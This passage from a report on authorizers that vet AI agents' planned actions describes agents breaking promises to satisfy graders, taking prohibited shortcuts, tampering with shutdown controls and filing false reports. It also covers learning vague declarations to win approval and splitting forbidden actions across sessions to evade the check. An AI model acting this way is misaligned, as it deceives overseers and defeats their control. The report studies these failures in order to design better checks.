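The authorizer stopped data theft because theft usually requires a combination of actions. It was much weaker against direct harm, where one permitted action with the wrong details is enough. It would not detect a wrong amount in a permitted payment, so it can't replace the comparison with the clerk's message. The reductions in destruction and manipulation came mainly from a separate check against the task's declared intent. The person or system that starts the session writes that intent declaration, so the planner can't game it.

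The 0% results also depend on a complete list of pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair, data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. The results depend on correct labels too, and a label that is too mild does as much harm when it comes from the system's own tool list as when it comes from the planner. On ASB, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks passed because the test's classifier had labelled two types of data-export tool as ordinary "write" tools.

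The authorizer checks the history of only one session, so an agent can get a forbidden combination of actions past it by splitting them across two sessions. Muruaga acknowledges this limit and that the tests didn't include an attacker who adapts to refusals over many turns. The protection lowered the task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when the tests simulated a person approving high-impact actions.

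### Cheap talk and checkable claims

Economic theory helps explain why an authorizer should rely on facts it can check. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when making it doesn't directly affect the speaker's payoff and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. The paper shows that when their interests differ, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, though the message can be more informative when their interests are closer.

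Suppose a task needs a budget between 0 and 1,000 euros, with every amount equally likely, and only the planner knows the amount. The authorizer wants to grant exactly what the task needs, but the planner always prefers 100 euros more. For both, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the preferred budget. If the authorizer believed exact figures, the planner would add 100 to each one, so exact figures aren't credible. Two rough statements can be:

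| Planner's statement | True need | Budget granted |
|---|---|---|
| "Small task" | 0 to 300 euros | 150 euros |
| "Large task" | 300 to 1,000 euros | 650 euros |

A planner that needs exactly 300 euros would like 400, which is 250 away from both grants, so it has no reason to prefer either statement. A planner that needs less does better by saying "small", and one that needs more does better by saying "large". No finer set of statements would be credible in this example. If the planner wanted at least 250 euros more than it needed, the authorizer could learn nothing even from these two statements.

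According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can credibly reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but its messages carry no information if their interests are directly opposed. A well-behaved planner may be close to the first case, and one that follows an attacker's instructions may be close to the second, but the authorizer can't tell which it has.

Vagueness is less useful when claims can be checked. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller who can withhold information but can't lie about the number of apples in a box. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. The seller's best policy is therefore to disclose the exact number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result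 for a salesman, provided that communication is free and the buyer can detect any withholding.

The authorizer can copy these sceptical buyers. If a checkable field is missing or vague, it should assume the most harmful value the declaration allows, so "up to 10,000 euros" counts as a payment of 10,000 euros. A planner that needs only 480 euros then has a better chance of approval if it gives the exact figure.

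Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which a third party can measure, with a promise that a product will "make the buyer happy". The amount in a declaration can be measured like the weight, but the purpose is closer to the promise. When buyers can't verify quality, Grossman suggests a warranty against something they can observe, such as a car breaking down. When a company can't verify an action's purpose, it can do something roughly equivalent, such as requiring that a deletion remain reversible for a week and restoring the files if anyone misses them.

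### When a false statement pays

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as "two extremes in a continuum". Many declarations fall in between, because a check or an audit catches some false statements and misses others. Suppose a false statement brings a gain *g* if nobody detects it and a penalty *c* if someone does, while an honest statement brings neither. If the probability of detection is *p*, lying pays on average when:

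(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *c* > 0, or *p* < *g* / (*g* + *c*)

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 100, the threshold is 10 ÷ 110, or 9.1%. These invented detection rates show how much depends on the field:

| False statement about | Chance of detection | Average result with a penalty of 100 | Penalty needed to remove the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount, which the authorizer nearly always checks | 99% | −98.9 | 0.1 |
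| A fact that auditors check in one case out of five | 20% | −12 | 40 |
| A fact that auditors check in one case out of 20 | 5% | +4.5 | 190 |
| The purpose, which almost nobody can check | 0.1% | +9.9 | 9,990 |

A refusal alone is almost enough to deter a planner from misstating the amount, but deterring a false purpose would take a penalty of about a thousand times the gain. The calculation also assumes that the lie is detected in time to prevent the gain. If an audit finds it only after an irreversible action, lying is worthwhile whenever *p* is below *g* / *c*, which raises the threshold to 10%.

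Penalties may not influence an AI planner as they would a firm, which has money to lose and expects to do business next year. A planner owns nothing, and if the company ends its session, a model with no memory of the event starts its next task unchanged. A warning in the prompt might change the model's behaviour, but only as any other text in the prompt might. A penalty imposed by the developer during training changes how the model behaves later, but only for the kinds of false statement that the training process detects.

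Penalties also do nothing about honest errors, and a penalty on the planner doesn't affect an attacker who plants text in an invoice. Penalties may work better on the company that supplies or deploys the planner, since it has money at stake and can pay for better checks.

### Training on approvals

A planner can learn to make misleading declarations without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer rewards the planner with 1 point for each approval and none for a refusal, and the planner often has to delete old supplier files. The authorizer approves the accurate description, "permanently delete 40 files", 60% of the time and the vague one, "tidy the supplier folder", 90% of the time. Because the vague description earns more reward on average, training makes the planner use it more often.

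The developer could deduct 3 points whenever an audit catches the vague wording. If audits catch a share *q* of these declarations, the average reward is 0.9 − 3*q*. The average falls below the accurate wording's 0.6 only if audits catch more than 10%. A better solution is for the authorizer to compute the effect from the call. Both wordings then have the same chance of approval, so training gives the planner no reason to prefer either. The developer can also reward accurate declarations that the authorizer rightly refuses.

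A more general danger is that a model learns to satisfy whatever scores it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful outputs.

The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The models broke the promise at these rates:

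| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Tests of coding style showed a similar trend. The models increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. The team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, explains that when the grader is imperfect, a model can pursue what looks correct rather than what is correct.

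The promise resembles an intent declaration because the model makes it before acting. An authorizer that enforced the promise would block the restricted tool whatever the model believed, but one that only recorded it would have a false record in 87% of the late version's runs under the first belief.

Applying these results to planners and authorizers goes beyond the data. Højmark and colleagues count monitors of deployed models as graders, so a reward-seeking planner might treat an authorizer as one, but they didn't test an authorizer. The versions of o3 had received no safety training, so released models may behave differently. The beliefs came from invented documents, whereas a working planner would have to infer an authorizer's preferences from approvals and refusals. The upward trend comes from one training run, which didn't test whether rewarding approvals causes it. The researchers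 also warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach a model what its graders punish, which is plausible, but these experiments don't establish it.

### What agents report about their own actions

Two 2026 studies compared what agents did with what they reported afterwards. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models office and computing tasks with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. Most versions of the tasks prohibited the shortcut. The models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

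Some of the final reports were false. After moving another team's computing credits without approval, Gemini Flash described the move as a "finance-approved credit transfer". Gemini Pro changed a system's shutdown controls and then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. An authorizer could check a claim of finance approval against the company's records before a transfer. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues selected these examples by reading the runs and don't report how common false claims were. They caution that the mismatches alone don't establish deliberate deception.

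The study's clearest result is that agents took shortcuts more often when the official procedure was blocked, in 37 of 210 runs compared with 4 of 210. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs with the procedure blocked, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report the problem. A reminder of the policy worked equally well. An authorizer should therefore offer the planner an honest way to stop, such as "I can't pay this invoice because the account is missing".

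*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) found a different kind of mismatch. Four open-weight models served customers of a simulated bank in 3,120 conversations, and 287 of these contained a violation of the bank's rules. In 26.1% of the violations, the agent's message denied the action it had carried out. Typically, the agent cancelled a loan after the 14-day limit and then told the customer that it couldn't do so because the period had expired. Agents claimed to have completed an action that they hadn't in only about 0.1% of conversations.

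Many of the denials look like mistakes. They were most common, at 41.3% of violations, when the model wrote its list of actions and its message in a single reply. In several of these cases, the model corrected its date calculation partway through the message, after it had already listed the forbidden action. The figures are approximate, because two language models identified the denials and a person checked only 100 conversations. The customers' scripted second message assumed that the agent had refused, which may have prompted some of the denials.

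Huyut also tested a second copy of the model as a reviewer that approved or blocked each action before it ran. Violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4% of conversations with no increase in wrongful refusals. The reviewer didn't improve results on the 14-day limit, probably because it made the same mistakes with dates as the agent. A few lines of ordinary code can count the days correctly, so an authorizer should count them itself.

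Neither study establishes how often planners misstate an action before they take it. A gaming planner has a stronger reason to mislead in a declaration than in a report written afterwards, because the declaration can determine whether the action happens. But the authorizer can compare the declaration with the call before deciding whether to refuse it. To measure the net effect, researchers would need to run the same tasks with and without an authorizer that reads declarations, and vary whether an accurate declaration leads to a refusal. Meanwhile, generating the declaration from the final call would prevent the slip that Huyut found.
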